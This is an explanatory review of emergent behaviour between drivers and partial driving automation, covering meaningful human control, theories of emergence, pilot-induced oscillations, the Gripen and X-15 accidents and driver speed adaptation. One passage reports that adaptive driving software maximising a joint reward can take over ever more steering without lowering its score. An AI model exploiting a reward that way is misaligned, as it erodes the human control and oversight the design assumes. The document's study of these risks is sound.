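# Unwanted emergent behaviour when people and automation adapt to each other, and its effect on meaningful human control

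## Partial automation, adaptation and meaningful human control

Partial driving automation steers a car and controls its speed while a human driver watches the road and stays responsible for what the car does. People use such cars for years, and their driving habits change as they do. The car may also change, because its software learns from the driver or because the manufacturer updates it. Changes in the driver can lead to changes in the car, and vice versa.

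*Mitigating undesirable emergent behavior arising between driver and semi-automated vehicle* (Melman, Beckers and Abbink, 2020) sketches a loop in which a car progressively replaces its driver, offered as an illustration without measurements. Suppose a commuter buys a car whose lane-keeping software adjusts the strength of its steering support to the driver. She watches it closely for the first few weeks. The software works well, so she relaxes and starts to drive a little faster, look away a little longer and correct the steering later. The software detects that she is contributing less and driving closer to the limit, and it increases its support. The next drive takes even less effort, so she relaxes further.

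The danger arises when the car leaves its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which engineers designed the system. The driver must then take over, but the loop of adaptation has left the driver out of practice and looking elsewhere. Nobody designed this outcome, and researchers call it emergent because it arises from driver and car together and nobody could predict it by studying either alone. It also casts doubt on the assumption in traffic law and vehicle engineering that the person in the driving seat is in control and can therefore answer for the car. Philosophers and engineers call the kind of control that would justify this assumption "meaningful human control".

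### What the driver still has to do

SAE International's standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Partial automation is Level 2. *Human behaviour with automated driving systems* (Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the definitions from the standard's 2018 edition. At Level 1, the system controls steering or speed, but not both at once. At Level 2, it controls both together for a sustained period, within the conditions it was designed for (its operational design domain), while the driver detects and responds to objects and events and supervises the system. At Level 3, the system performs the whole driving task while engaged, and the person in the seat has to step in only when the system requests it or when another part of the vehicle fails.

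Level 2 is therefore the highest level at which the driver must constantly watch the road. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) points out that most commercially available systems operate at this level. It calls this a paradox, because these systems demand constant attention from people who have much less to do.

SAE defines the levels of driving automation by the role the design gives each party, regardless of what that party then does. In its own example, a driver who stops monitoring the road while using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance to the car ahead, still has the role of driver. This is a sensible way to classify products, but it also means that a driver can gradually stop doing the job without any change in the car's level or in the duties everybody assumes she is performing.

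Regulators have widened what the car may do while keeping the driver's duty in place. UN Regulation 171, which covers systems of this type, entered into force on 30 September 2024 and leaves the driver fully responsible for monitoring the surroundings and the system, according to CLEPA, the European association of automotive suppliers. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed rules under which the car may begin manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. The driver may have her hands off the wheel during these manoeuvres on motorways but must keep them on elsewhere. The main safeguard is a check that she is looking ahead. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), a statement from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, objects that a driver can look ahead with her mind elsewhere. In June 2026 a UN committee adopted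 a new series of amendments to Regulation 171, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3* (2026).

### Sharing and trading control

Designers can combine a driver's steering with a machine's in different ways, and the choice affects what the driver gets used to. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) distinguished *shared* control, in which human and computer work on the same task at the same time, from *traded* control, in which they work on it at different times. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) starts from these definitions.

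Under traded control, the driver hands the steering to the automation, supervises, and occasionally takes the steering back. Under haptic shared control, a motor applies torque to the steering wheel while the driver holds it. The driver feels the torque and can go along with it, add to it or resist it, and the wheel stays coupled to the car's direction. De Winter and colleagues reserve the word "shared" for tasks that either party could, in the right conditions, perform alone. This excludes a warning light, which only advises, and the computer that stabilises a military aircraft too unstable for any pilot to fly unaided. A driver can also use both arrangements at once, sharing control of the steering through haptic support while trading control of the speed through adaptive cruise control.

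George and colleagues built both haptic shared control and traded control in a driving simulator. In each, a simple controller steered towards a pre-recorded path. Under haptic shared control, the controller and the driver both applied torque to the wheel throughout. Under traded control, any torque from the driver above 0.2 newton metres, roughly what a 100-gram weight hung from the rim would exert, cut the automation's authority to zero. Once the driver's torque had stayed below that threshold for more than a second, the automation gradually regained full authority. In every automated trial, the path led towards a motorcyclist whom the system had, in the scenario, failed to detect. This was a silent failure, meaning that no warning sounded, and only a driver who noticed it could prevent the crash.

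Abbink argues that haptic shared control keeps drivers involved enough to catch such errors, because they act on the wheel continuously. One co-author takes the other side of the debate and defends traded control as the more promising route to road safety. Abbink and both co-authors conclude that traded control works better in simple surroundings and shared control in moderately complex ones. They base this mostly on argument, and found only a few studies that had tested the two side by side.

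### Who adapts to whom

In 1990 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development defined behavioural adaptation in driving as behaviour that may follow a change to the road, vehicle or user and that those who introduced the change did not intend. De Winter and colleagues give an example from shipping. When shipowners fitted radar in the mid-twentieth century, crews used part of the improvement in what they could see to travel faster through the seaways. Drivers in a simulator similarly drove faster with adaptive cruise control than without it.

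The meaning of "behavioural adaptation" varies slightly between papers. De Winter and colleagues list behavioural adaptation, misuse (relying on automation too much) and disuse (leaving useful automation unused) as separate pitfalls, whereas Melman and colleagues treat misuse and disuse as forms of behavioural adaptation. In this broader sense, the term covers any change in how people act in response to a system. Such changes often cancel part of the system's benefit.

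A more consequential ambiguity is who adapts. Sometimes only the human adapts, while the machine follows fixed rules. Melman and colleagues describe earlier simulator work in which drivers began to speed once a haptic lane-keeping system supported them, and so lost the benefits that the system provided at a fixed speed. The researchers then made the support weaker above the speed limit, and drivers settled near the limit. The revised system responded to drivers from moment to moment, but its rule did not change during the experiment, so only the drivers adapted.

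In other cases the software changes while the driver keeps the same habits. Melman and colleagues point to algorithms that infer a driver's preferences from her behaviour after the car is on the road. A manufacturer's update is another example if the driver does not notice it. A driver who has learned where the old version made mistakes may watch for the wrong ones in the new version.

Co-adaptation requires each side's behaviour to change the other's. If a driver grows complacent in the same month that a scheduled software update arrives, both the driver and the software have changed, but her complacency did not cause the update, and engineers could study the two changes separately. They could not do this for the commuter in the opening example, because the software learns from her late corrections to do more, and the extra help makes her correct even later.

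An experiment can show people and automation adapting to each other only if both can change during it. A study that gives people a car with software that does not change can measure human adaptation, but it will miss this mutual adaptation however long it runs. A test of a learning algorithm on recorded driving misses human adaptation, because the recorded drivers cannot react to the algorithm. Melman and colleagues make the related criticism that developers often base vehicle algorithms on data gathered in isolation, for example by imitating ordinary manual driving.

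### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates among governments and campaigners in the 2010s about weapons that could select and attack targets without further human intervention. The campaign organisation Article 36 proposed that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. A 2015 open letter, signed by more than a thousand AI and robotics researchers, called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Many agreed with the principle, but nobody had a detailed account of what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) set out to supply one and applied it to automated driving.

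A person can be present without being in control. An operator whose only job is to push a button by reflex when a light comes on is "in the loop", but has too little information and too few options to influence what happens. Another operator may have causal influence but lack the psychological capacity to respond, or misjudge what the machine can do. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023), in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, apply this point to cars. They use "operational control" for the ability to work the vehicle's controls, and conclude from analyses of crashes that it can exist without meaningful control. One reason is the time drivers need to take over from the automation. They cite takeover times of between 2 and 26 seconds, and a car at 100 km/h travels about 720 metres in 26 seconds.

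Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza for their positive account of meaningful human control. Fischer and Ravizza hold that a person is responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven let the mechanism include machines as well as minds, and derive two necessary conditions for such control.

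The *tracking condition* requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. Its behaviour must also be such that it would have differed accordingly had the facts or the reasons been different, which good results so far do not establish. For example, an image classifier told wolves from huskies without error, but researchers discovered that it was using the background. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in them, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

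A driver monitoring system that infers attention from torque on the steering wheel can fail when drivers adapt to it. The system works as long as drivers who hold the wheel also watch the road. Once a driver learns to rest a hand on the wheel while reading, the torque shows only that a hand is there.

The relevant reasons need not be the driver's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect an automated car to follow the traffic rules that public authorities set, along with some unwritten conventions, but possibly not one driver's own interpretation of them. Personalisation can conflict with this, because software that learns to tailgate from its owner becomes less responsive to everyone else on the road as it becomes more responsive to the owner. Meaningful human control also does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may have it under full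 meaningful human control, and is culpable because of that control.

The *tracing condition* requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold her to account for those effects. The name comes from cases such as drunk driving, where the driver is in no state to act responsibly at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to her earlier choice to drink.

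The condition requires one person to have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then satisfies the condition, although everyone has acted in good faith. The same problem arises with a Level 2 car when the engineers know its limits but assume that the driver will answer for its use, and the driver accepts that responsibility but trusts the car too much.

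It remains unsettled how well somebody must understand a system for it to be under meaningful human control. Heikoop and colleagues restate the condition so that somebody must "fully understand the real capabilities of the system", which is stricter than being in a position to understand them. A driver who has the car's manual but hasn't read it might meet the looser condition, but hardly any owner of a car that updates itself would meet the stricter one.

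### Four properties to design for

Engineers cannot build directly from tracking and tracing, so *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes four properties that are more practical. These came from structured brainstorming among engineers, computer scientists, designers and philosophers.

The system should have an explicit *moral operational design domain* and stay inside it. An ordinary operational design domain sets out where the car can operate, and the moral version adds where and how it ought to, given reasons such as avoiding crashes, saving time or giving older people more independence. A car might be able to hold 50 km/h past a school at closing time, but its makers might still decide that it should not. Geofencing, which confines a function to a mapped area, is one way to enforce such a limit. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that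 moral disagreement will blur the boundary, so they want humans to know about the boundary and to make the decision when departing from it seems right.

Driver and automation also need *compatible representations* of the task, their surroundings and each other's abilities. The most basic mismatch in a car is over who is driving. If the driver believes the automation has control, while the automation's software has assigned control to her, nobody is steering. Both sides have to update their representations as the situation and the relevant reasons change, so that the representations stay compatible.

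The property that bears most directly on a relaxed driver is *sufficient ability and authority*. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take over a rule from earlier work by Flemisch and colleagues, which one can write as an ordering:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and should have authority only over what they are able to control. A Level 2 driver has ample authority, since she may brake or steer whenever she likes. But if she has lost track of the traffic, her skills have faded, or the car alerts her at the last second, she is no longer able to control everything she has authority over. This violates the second requirement, yet her responsibility is unchanged.

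The remaining property is an *explicit link to a responsible human*. Anyone who makes a morally weighty decision about the system, such as an engineer choosing how long a driver may look away before a warning sounds, should be aware at the time that they are responsible for it. After a crash, investigators should be able to trace what the car did back to the human decisions behind it. The link can also involve the driver. In one example from Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a car recognises an accident, pulls off the road, and then reminds its driver of her duty to help the victims.

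They consider all four properties necessary, but not sufficient even together. Each property comes in degrees, and they leave how much of it a given system needs to case-by-case judgement. The properties are design proposals, so whether a particular car has them has to be measured, and George and colleagues have begun asking drivers about this.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention two threats to a driver's ability that arise from ordinary use. Drivers who seldom take part in the driving may lose skill, and drivers with steering assistance may speed, which leaves them less able to keep the car within its proper domain. A test before sale can examine only the current software and must assume that the driver behaves as the design expects. Both the software and the driver's behaviour may be different two years later, so a system that met the conditions for meaningful human control when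 it was sold might stop meeting them through use.

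## What makes behaviour emergent, with the case of pilots and aircraft

If a driver and a car can change each other after the sale, engineers need to know whether anyone could have predicted the result, and from what information. The answer depends on the sense in which the result is emergent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, the idea goes back at least to Aristotle, and the philosopher G. H. Lewes first used the term for it in the 1870s. Philosophers broadly agree that an emergent feature depends on the parts of a system and is also in some way independent of them, though they disagree about what this independence is.

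### Weak and strong emergence

On the loosest view, an emergent property is any property that a whole has and its parts could not have, such as the fluidity of water, which a single molecule cannot have. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau calls this nominal emergence and considers it very broad, because it includes properties that anyone can easily work out from the parts. A lane-keeping system's ability to keep a car in its lane is emergent in this sense, since no camera or motor can do so by itself.

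Strong emergence has a much stricter definition. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truths about it from truths about its parts, even in principle. He thinks consciousness is the only clear example. A colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about the brain still could not deduce what it is like to see red. Bedau finds no evidence that strong emergence plays any role in contemporary science.

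Bedau's proposal, weak emergence, lies between these two. The parts and the rules of their interaction completely determine the behaviour of the whole, but the interactions are so entangled that one can derive that behaviour only by simulating them step by step. The standard example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to the state of their neighbours. Some patterns, called gliders, move across the grid. The rules make gliders inevitable from certain starting positions, yet someone who read the rules would be unlikely to guess that gliders existed. By contrast, one can calculate a pendulum's position at any later time directly from a formula, without simulating the moments in between.

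Research on people and machines needs the weak sense of emergence. Nothing about the loop between the commuter and her car suggests that it is strongly emergent, which would mean that engineers could not predict it however much they knew about drivers and software. Drivers are conscious, but an engineer can predict when a driver will look up from her phone without deducing what driving feels like to her.

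Weak emergence also explains why it is not enough to study the person or the automation alone. It arises in systems whose parts respond to their neighbours. For example, a driver may steer differently in a car that corrects her steering.

In practice, the line between weak and strong emergence can blur. Axelsson (2022), in *What Systems Engineers Should Know About Emergence*, prefers to place phenomena on a continuous scale of emergence, according to how hard they are to deduce. If simulating a phenomenon would take longer than the project allows, Axelsson advises engineers to treat it as if it were strongly emergent, and to study how it relates to other features of the whole system without trying to derive it from the parts. For example, a manufacturer that cannot simulate a year of somebody's driving could still measure how quickly owners take over the steering after one month and after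 twelve.

### How the idea reached drivers and cars

Ergonomics, the study of how people work with machines and other equipment, long assumed that a designer fixes who does what. Later systems let the division of labour shift from moment to moment. In *Emerging challenges in cognitive ergonomics* (2001), Lee expected that with swarms of small robots or software agents, it would depend on abilities that emerge while the human and the automation adapt to a changing environment. Lee also saw a problem with the usual statistics, which average observations over each experimental condition and count variation over time as error. Such an analysis would give the commuter's average attention over six months but would not show that it was falling.

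*Dynamical and Complex Behaviors in Human-Machine Co-Adaptive Systems* (Sawaragi, 2005) proposes a "co-adaptive design principle", which makes it a design goal that the user and the machine can each adapt to the other through their experience of working together. Sawaragi applied the principle to the remote operation of robots, and hoped that new forms of mutual dependence would emerge and keep people actively involved. The principle treats human and machine as equivalent partners. That assumption does not easily fit a Level 2 car, because the driver alone is accountable for what the driver and the car do together.

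*Ergonomics and sustainability* (Dekker, Hancock and Wilkin, 2012) argues more critically that ergonomics usually studies closed systems, in which researchers can identify and control every part, whereas emergent properties belong to open systems. In one of its examples, demand for mobile phones threatens gorillas in the Congo. Phones need a metal from coltan ore, and mining the ore contributes to conflict and destroys habitat, although no phone designer chose these effects.

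Dekker and colleagues draw all their examples from sustainability, so the examples support a general way of thinking but provide no evidence about automation. They also hold that nobody can ever fully know a complex system. This problem is more manageable for one driver and one car, because researchers can observe them together in a simulator.

Melman and colleagues applied the idea to drivers and cars, and identified how the software can contribute to the loop. Engineers often give such software a reward function, which is a score it is designed to maximise. A score for the joint performance of driver and car may be the same whether the driver or the software keeps the car in its lane, so the software can do more and more of the steering without lowering the score. Their remedy combines better models of drivers, predictions of how drivers will adapt, and a design that lets driver and software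 each sense what the other is doing.

### Emergent or merely unforeseen?

A sceptic could reply that "emergent" only means "unforeseen", and that when a car does something its engineers had not thought of, the technical term makes their oversight sound like a law of nature. Some of the philosophy supports this complaint. Chalmers defines weak emergence as what is unexpected given the principles that govern the parts, which is looser than Bedau's definition. In an older note that he reprints, he calls emergence "a psychological property" because it depends partly on what an observer finds interesting and hard to deduce. Axelsson adds that surprise wears off, because once somebody has described a phenomenon, others can anticipate it without having seen it.

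The sceptic is right that surprise depends on the observer, so emergence should not be defined by it. Whether a behaviour depends on both the person and the automation is a separate question. A camera that fails to detect motorcyclists at dusk may surprise its designers, but it would miss them whoever was driving. The commuter's loop would still need both her and the software even if every engineer at the company had expected it.

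A replacement test can tell these cases apart. Engineers observe a behaviour in the human and the machine together, then run the same situation twice more, once with a fixed model in place of the person and once with a fixed model in place of the machine. The side that remains is free to respond and change. Each model reproduces the replaced side's average response in ordinary use, and keeps to that response whatever the other side does. If the behaviour vanishes in both runs, it depends on each side responding to the other.

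In the commuter's case, the loop continues only if both the commuter and the software can change. If the software were paired with an average driver who never changed, it would increase its support to some level and stop there. Likewise, the commuter would relax only to some point if the software always gave average support.

By this test, drivers who speed up when a haptic lane-keeping system supports them show human adaptation rather than emergent behaviour, because the speeding would stop if the driver did not adapt but would continue if only the machine did not. Melman and colleagues use a looser definition and treat such adaptation as an important source of emergent behaviour.

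Replacing one side with a fixed model shows much more than removing it, though removal would be simpler. Axelsson notes that if two elements produce an emergent phenomenon and one is removed, the phenomenon cannot persist, because it would have to come from the element that remains. By this test, nearly all the behaviour of a Level 2 car would look emergent, because the car would soon stop doing almost anything without a driver. A fixed model keeps the car driving while ruling out adaptation on one side.

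The test has two weaknesses. Researchers must record a person's average behaviour before she adapts to the machine, or the model will already include that adaptation. An average can also hide a small group of drivers who behave very differently from the rest and may be the ones who crash.

### Pilot and aircraft as one loop

The oldest well-understood example comes from aviation. In a pilot-induced oscillation, the aircraft swings back and forth, for instance nose up and nose down, because the pilot's corrections take effect too late and push it past the point she was aiming for. This has occurred in aircraft from the Wright Flyer to modern jets, according to Systems Technology, Inc.'s *Investigating the role of rate limiting in pilot induced oscillations*. The oscillation develops within seconds, whereas the commuter's habits drift over many trips, and this shorter timescale makes it easier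 to analyse.

In the 1960s the American engineer Duane McRuer and his collaborators found a regularity in how people control vehicles. Pilots change their own way of responding to suit the aircraft. If it reacts sluggishly, they anticipate, and if it reacts directly, they smooth their inputs. As a result, very different aircraft behave much alike once a trained pilot is flying them. McRuer's crossover model describes the pilot and aircraft together, for a pilot who is trying to correct a visible error:

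pilot and aircraft together = w × e^(−T×s) / s

Engineers use the symbol s to describe how a system responds to slow and fast signals. Dividing by s means corrections accumulate over time, and e^(−T×s) represents a delay of T seconds. The pair therefore corrects at a rate equal to w times the error T seconds ago. The delay T includes the pilot's reaction time and lags in the aircraft. The crossover frequency w measures how tight the control is. With w = 3 radians per second and no delay, the pair would remove about two thirds of an error in a third of a second.

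The delay causes the trouble. When the nose reaches the right position, the pair is still correcting for where it was T seconds earlier, so it overshoots. Whether the overshoots die out depends on the phase margin, which is the amount of further lag, measured as an angle, that the loop could absorb before it became unstable:

phase margin = 90 − 57.3 × w × T degrees

The factor 57.3 converts radians to degrees. With a positive margin, each swing is smaller than the last and the aircraft settles. With a margin of zero the swings stay the same size, and with a negative margin they grow.

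Suppose that w is 3 radians per second and T is 0.3 seconds. The margin is then 38 degrees, which is fairly comfortable. If something in the aircraft adds 0.2 seconds of delay, only 4 degrees remain. The aircraft now wallows, and the pilot sees larger errors than before. The natural response is to make bigger and quicker corrections. This raises w, so the same delay takes up a larger part of each cycle and the margin shrinks further. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, an increase in w of about 5 per cent is enough to make the swings persist, compared with about 75 per cent for a delay of 0.3 seconds. A pilot caught in such an oscillation can often stop it by easing off or letting go of the stick, which is hard to do close to the ground.

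We can use the same formula for a replacement test. Suppose the extra delay appears only when the pilot moves the stick quickly, and the pilot who tries harder raises w to 4.

| | Aircraft's usual delay (T = 0.3 s) | Longer delay (T = 0.5 s) |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot's usual effort (w = 3) | 38 degrees | 4 degrees |
| Pilot tries harder (w = 4) | 21 degrees | −25 degrees |

In the model, the margin stays slightly positive if the pilot never tries harder or if the aircraft's delay never grows. The oscillation grows only when the pilot tries harder and the delay also increases. Neither the pilot nor the aircraft has to learn anything lasting, so behaviour can be emergent in this sense without co-adaptation.

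Strictly, Bedau's definition would exclude this example, because a one-line formula now predicts the oscillation without a simulation. But the formula describes the pilot and aircraft together. Testing the pilot's reflexes on the ground and the aircraft on autopilot would not supply w, because the pilot chooses how hard to work in response to how the aircraft handles. For human-machine research, the most important part of weak emergence is that predicting the behaviour, whether easy or hard, requires a model or an observation of the person and the machine together.

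### Why the delay grows

The crossover model is linear, so it predicts that an unstable oscillation will grow for ever. Real control surfaces, such as the flaps that tilt the nose up or down, have limited range and speed. *Limit Cycle PIO Analysis with Asymmetric Saturation* describes pilot-induced oscillations as limit cycles, which are self-sustaining oscillations, and concludes that simulating them requires a model of both pilot and aircraft.

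The limit on how fast the control surfaces can move is especially dangerous because it adds delay just when the pilot is trying hardest. Powered actuators move the surfaces of a modern aircraft, and each actuator has a maximum rate. The surface keeps up with small, slow stick movements, but if the pilot moves the stick far and fast, the surface is still travelling in one direction when she has already reversed her command. *Unified Pilot-Induced Oscillation Theory* (Klyde, McRuer and Myers, 1995), an analysis for the US Air Force, therefore includes rate limiting.

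A Swedish fighter, the JAS 39 Gripen, crashed in this way during a display over Stockholm in August 1993. The Gripen is fly-by-wire, meaning that computers translate the pilot's stick movements into commands to the control surfaces. Its airframe is unstable by design, which makes it agile but means the surfaces must adjust constantly to keep it flying. The pilot made large, rapid stick movements, the surfaces reached their maximum rate, and the aircraft's response lagged behind his commands. He ejected within seconds, and the aircraft crashed on an island in the city without killing anyone.

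Swedish investigators found that the manufacturer knew such stick movements could set off an oscillation, but considered this too unlikely to warn pilots about. The sceptic's account does not fit this accident, because the behaviour depended on both pilot and aircraft, and the aircraft's designers had foreseen it.

### The X-15, whose controller adapted

The Gripen's computers followed fixed rules, but the machine can adapt too. NASA and the US Air Force flew three X-15s, which were rocket-powered research aircraft, from 1959 to 1968, and one of them carried an adaptive flight controller called the MH-96. This aircraft broke up in flight on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. The crash was still the only accident to have killed the crew of an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control when Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) reviewed it for NASA in *A Comprehensive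 Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*.

The MH-96 adjusted its gain, which is how strongly the controller moves the surfaces in response to a given error. The X-15 climbed from ordinary air to the edge of space, where control surfaces have almost nothing to push against, so no single gain suited the whole flight. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), explain how the controller chose one. A filter picked out oscillations in its output at around half a cycle per second, where instability tended to begin, and the gain computer compared their size with a threshold:

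y = size of the oscillation − threshold

The computer lowered the gain when y was positive and raised it again when the aircraft was steady, so the gain stayed as high as stability allowed. Pilots generally rated this X-15 as good as the other two or better, especially during re-entry. But the method kept the loop close to instability by design, much as a pilot does by trying ever harder. Barshi, Statler and Orr, who reconstructed the flight second by second, report in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* that engineers already knew the MH-96 tended to oscillate at or near its maximum gain.

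One minute after launch, the motor in an experiment on the wing began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Warning lights came on, and Adams reported them. He switched his main attitude instrument to a precision mode that pilots used only occasionally. While he rocked the wings for another experiment, the aircraft banked further than planned and its nose began to drift slowly to the right. Ground controllers, whose data had become erratic, kept telling him his heading was good.

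Adams then used a stick on his left to take direct control of the small thrusters that turn the aircraft in thin air. The evidence suggests that he responded to the instrument as though it were in its normal mode and forgot to disengage the MH-96. Within a minute he reported a spin. After three turns the aircraft came out of it into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth between their limits as fast as they could move. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that.

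Dydek and colleagues tested how much of this could be due to the controller. They simulated the aircraft and a reconstructed MH-96, and replaced the pilot with a fixed feedback rule that steered the aircraft back towards its planned speed and altitude. This excluded pilot errors such as misreading an instrument or forgetting a switch. They represented the electrical fault by suddenly making the right-hand surface that controls pitch and roll 80 per cent less effective. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb, and went into a spinning dive, while the adaptive gain oscillated.

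They therefore attribute the loss of control mainly to the controller. The fault changed how the aircraft responded, and the MH-96, even with its adjustable gain, could not control an aircraft so different from the one it was designed for. They credit Adams with the recovery from the spin. Their simulated aircraft never recovered, which they think is most likely because Adams used techniques that their fixed rule did not cover. The excessive wing-rocking did not appear in the simulation either, so the controller model does not account for it.

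This comes close to one half of a replacement test. The controller still oscillated when a fixed rule replaced the pilot, so the oscillation did not depend on a human adapting. However, Dydek and colleagues tuned the rule by a standard engineering method and did not fit it to Adams's flying. They also assumed the 80 per cent loss, so the simulation shows that such a fault would be enough to cause the crash, but not whether the fault occurred.

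Barshi and colleagues agree that the controller's oscillation destroyed the aircraft, but they give people a larger part in the events that led to it. In their judgement, Adams would probably have prevented the oscillation if he had disengaged the MH-96, and ground control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it at the first clear signs of malfunction. They do not conclude that Adams was careless, since he had no reliable control during the electrical disturbance, very likely could not recognise the control problems, and was under an extreme workload. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, likewise find that the failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments strongly affected his decisions. The final oscillation thus looks like a fault of the controller, but the events leading to it involved the pilot, the display and the ground crew together.

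Dydek and colleagues also tried a modern adaptive controller under the same simulated fault. When a control surface reaches its limit, the aircraft does not respond as commanded, and a naive controller would adjust its settings as if they had caused the error. The newer design calculates how much of the error comes from the limit and adapts only to the rest. With this controller, the simulated aircraft recovered and completed the manoeuvre. Dydek and colleagues conclude that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with such a controller. The simulation does not fully support this conclusion, because it left out the faulty displays and conflicting information that Adams faced.

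### When emergence is what designers want

Behaviour that depends on both the person and the automation can also be useful. Da Lio, Donà and colleagues (2021), in *The Biasing of Action Selection Produces Emergent Human-Robot Interactions in Autonomous Driving*, wanted a driver to be able to guide an automated car as a rider guides a horse, with hints that the horse interprets according to what it sees. Programming a rule for every hint is difficult because the same hint means different things in different places. A right-turn signal can mean a turn at a junction, a stop on a motorway's emergency lane, or a search for a parking space.

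Their software, the "co-driver", avoids such rules. Every 50 milliseconds it scores each available manoeuvre, lowers or cancels the scores of manoeuvres that would conflict with other traffic, and chooses the one with the highest score. The steering wheel and pedals change the scores instead of moving the car directly. Turning the wheel fully to the left doubles the score for the left lane and cuts the score for the right lane to a tenth. Pressing the accelerator favours manoeuvres with more acceleration.

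In one simulated trial, the car was following another at 45 km/h on a road with a limit of 50. The co-driver had found that it could overtake, but had scored this slightly lower than staying behind. When the driver turned the wheel modestly to the left, the score for overtaking became the higher of the two, and the car overtook and later returned to the right lane by itself. In another trial, a passing car blocked the left lane, so the score for moving left was zero. The driver turned the wheel all the way, but this only doubled the score, so nothing happened.

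Nobody wrote a rule that turning the wheel means "overtake", and the manoeuvre passes the replacement test. The car would have stayed behind with an average driver who gave no hints, and the hint would have had no effect if the co-driver had kept to its usual choice whatever the driver did. The designers intended this kind of cooperation, so emergent behaviour isn't always unwanted or surprising.

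The trials demonstrate a mechanism but do not show how people would use it. The inputs came from the arrow keys of a keyboard, and drivers' reactions were left to later work. Refusing unsafe requests also requires the co-driver to judge safety correctly, which Da Lio and colleagues think may hold for Level 3 and Level 4 systems within their operational design domain. When a Level 2 system is unsure about changing lanes, they suggest that the car do so only if the driver also steers that way, which would count as confirmation. They did not test this, and a driver used to the car refusing dangerous requests might confirm the change without checking the lane.

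## Why drivers change their driving when the car assists

Drivers who speed up when a lane-keeping system supports them are adapting to a machine whose rules stay the same. To predict how much faster they will drive, engineers need to know what drivers are trying to achieve when they choose a speed. Several psychologists have proposed that drivers adjust their speed to keep some quantity roughly constant, much as a thermostat keeps a room at one temperature. These proposals, known as homeostasis theories, differ over what the quantity is.

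### What drivers might hold constant

According to the risk homeostasis theory that the psychologist Gerald Wilde published in 1982, drivers accept a certain level of perceived risk in return for benefits such as arriving sooner. If the road feels safer than that, they drive faster or less carefully until the perceived risk returns to that level. Wilde drew on experiments from the 1960s, which *What determines drivers' speed?* (Melman, Abbink and colleagues, 2018) describes. A researcher named Taylor measured the skin conductance of 12 people as they drove near London. Skin conductance rises with sweating, and so with tension. Average skin conductance was about the same on busy shopping streets, where people drove slowly, as on fast country roads. Taylor admitted that the result would look the same if skin conductance had nothing to do with risk.

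The psychologist Ray Fuller proposed in 2005 that drivers keep the difficulty of the driving task constant. Difficulty and risk often rise together, but squeezing into a tight parking space is difficult without being dangerous. Fuller and two colleagues showed 40 people videos of roads at different speeds and asked how difficult it would be to drive at each speed. The ratings rose with speed. The study showed that people notice difficulty, but it could not show that drivers use difficulty to choose their speed, because the participants were not driving.

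*Modelling Intra-driver Behavioral Adaptation through Risk Sensitivity and Regime Transitions* (2025) models how drivers follow the car ahead. In the model, when the demands of the task exceed a driver's capacity, risk-averse drivers leave a larger gap, while risk-taking drivers carry on as before.

A different view, taken by Melman and colleagues in their 2020 paper on emergent behaviour, is that drivers "satisfice", meaning that they aim for performance that is good enough rather than the best possible. One way to measure this is by safety margins such as the time to line crossing, which is how long the car would take to leave its lane if the driver held the steering wheel and the speed steady. While plenty of time remains, the driver can ignore small errors. In a simulator study from 1996, van Winsum and Godthelp found that drivers took the gentlest curves about 60 per cent faster than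 the sharpest ones, but their shortest time to line crossing differed by only 14 per cent.

All of these theories have the structure of a feedback loop, in which the driver has a target, compares it with what she perceives, and corrects her speed:

gap = target − perceived difficulty

new speed = old speed + k × gap

The number k measures how strongly the driver reacts. Perceived risk can replace difficulty. The sign is reversed for safety margins, because a driver with more margin than she needs can speed up.

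Suppose a driver's target difficulty is 5 on a ten-point scale, driving at 100 km/h feels like a 5, and each extra km/h adds 0.1. Her car then gains a lane-keeping system that makes every speed feel 0.7 points easier. Her target has not changed, but 100 km/h now feels like 4.3, which leaves a gap of 0.7. If k is 5, she speeds up to 103.5 km/h, then to about 105, and eventually settles at 107, where the difficulty is 5 again. A driver who satisfices has a range of acceptable values instead of a single target. If anything between 4 and 6 is good enough for her, 4.3 is acceptable and she has no reason to speed up.

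### Comparing the theories in one simulator

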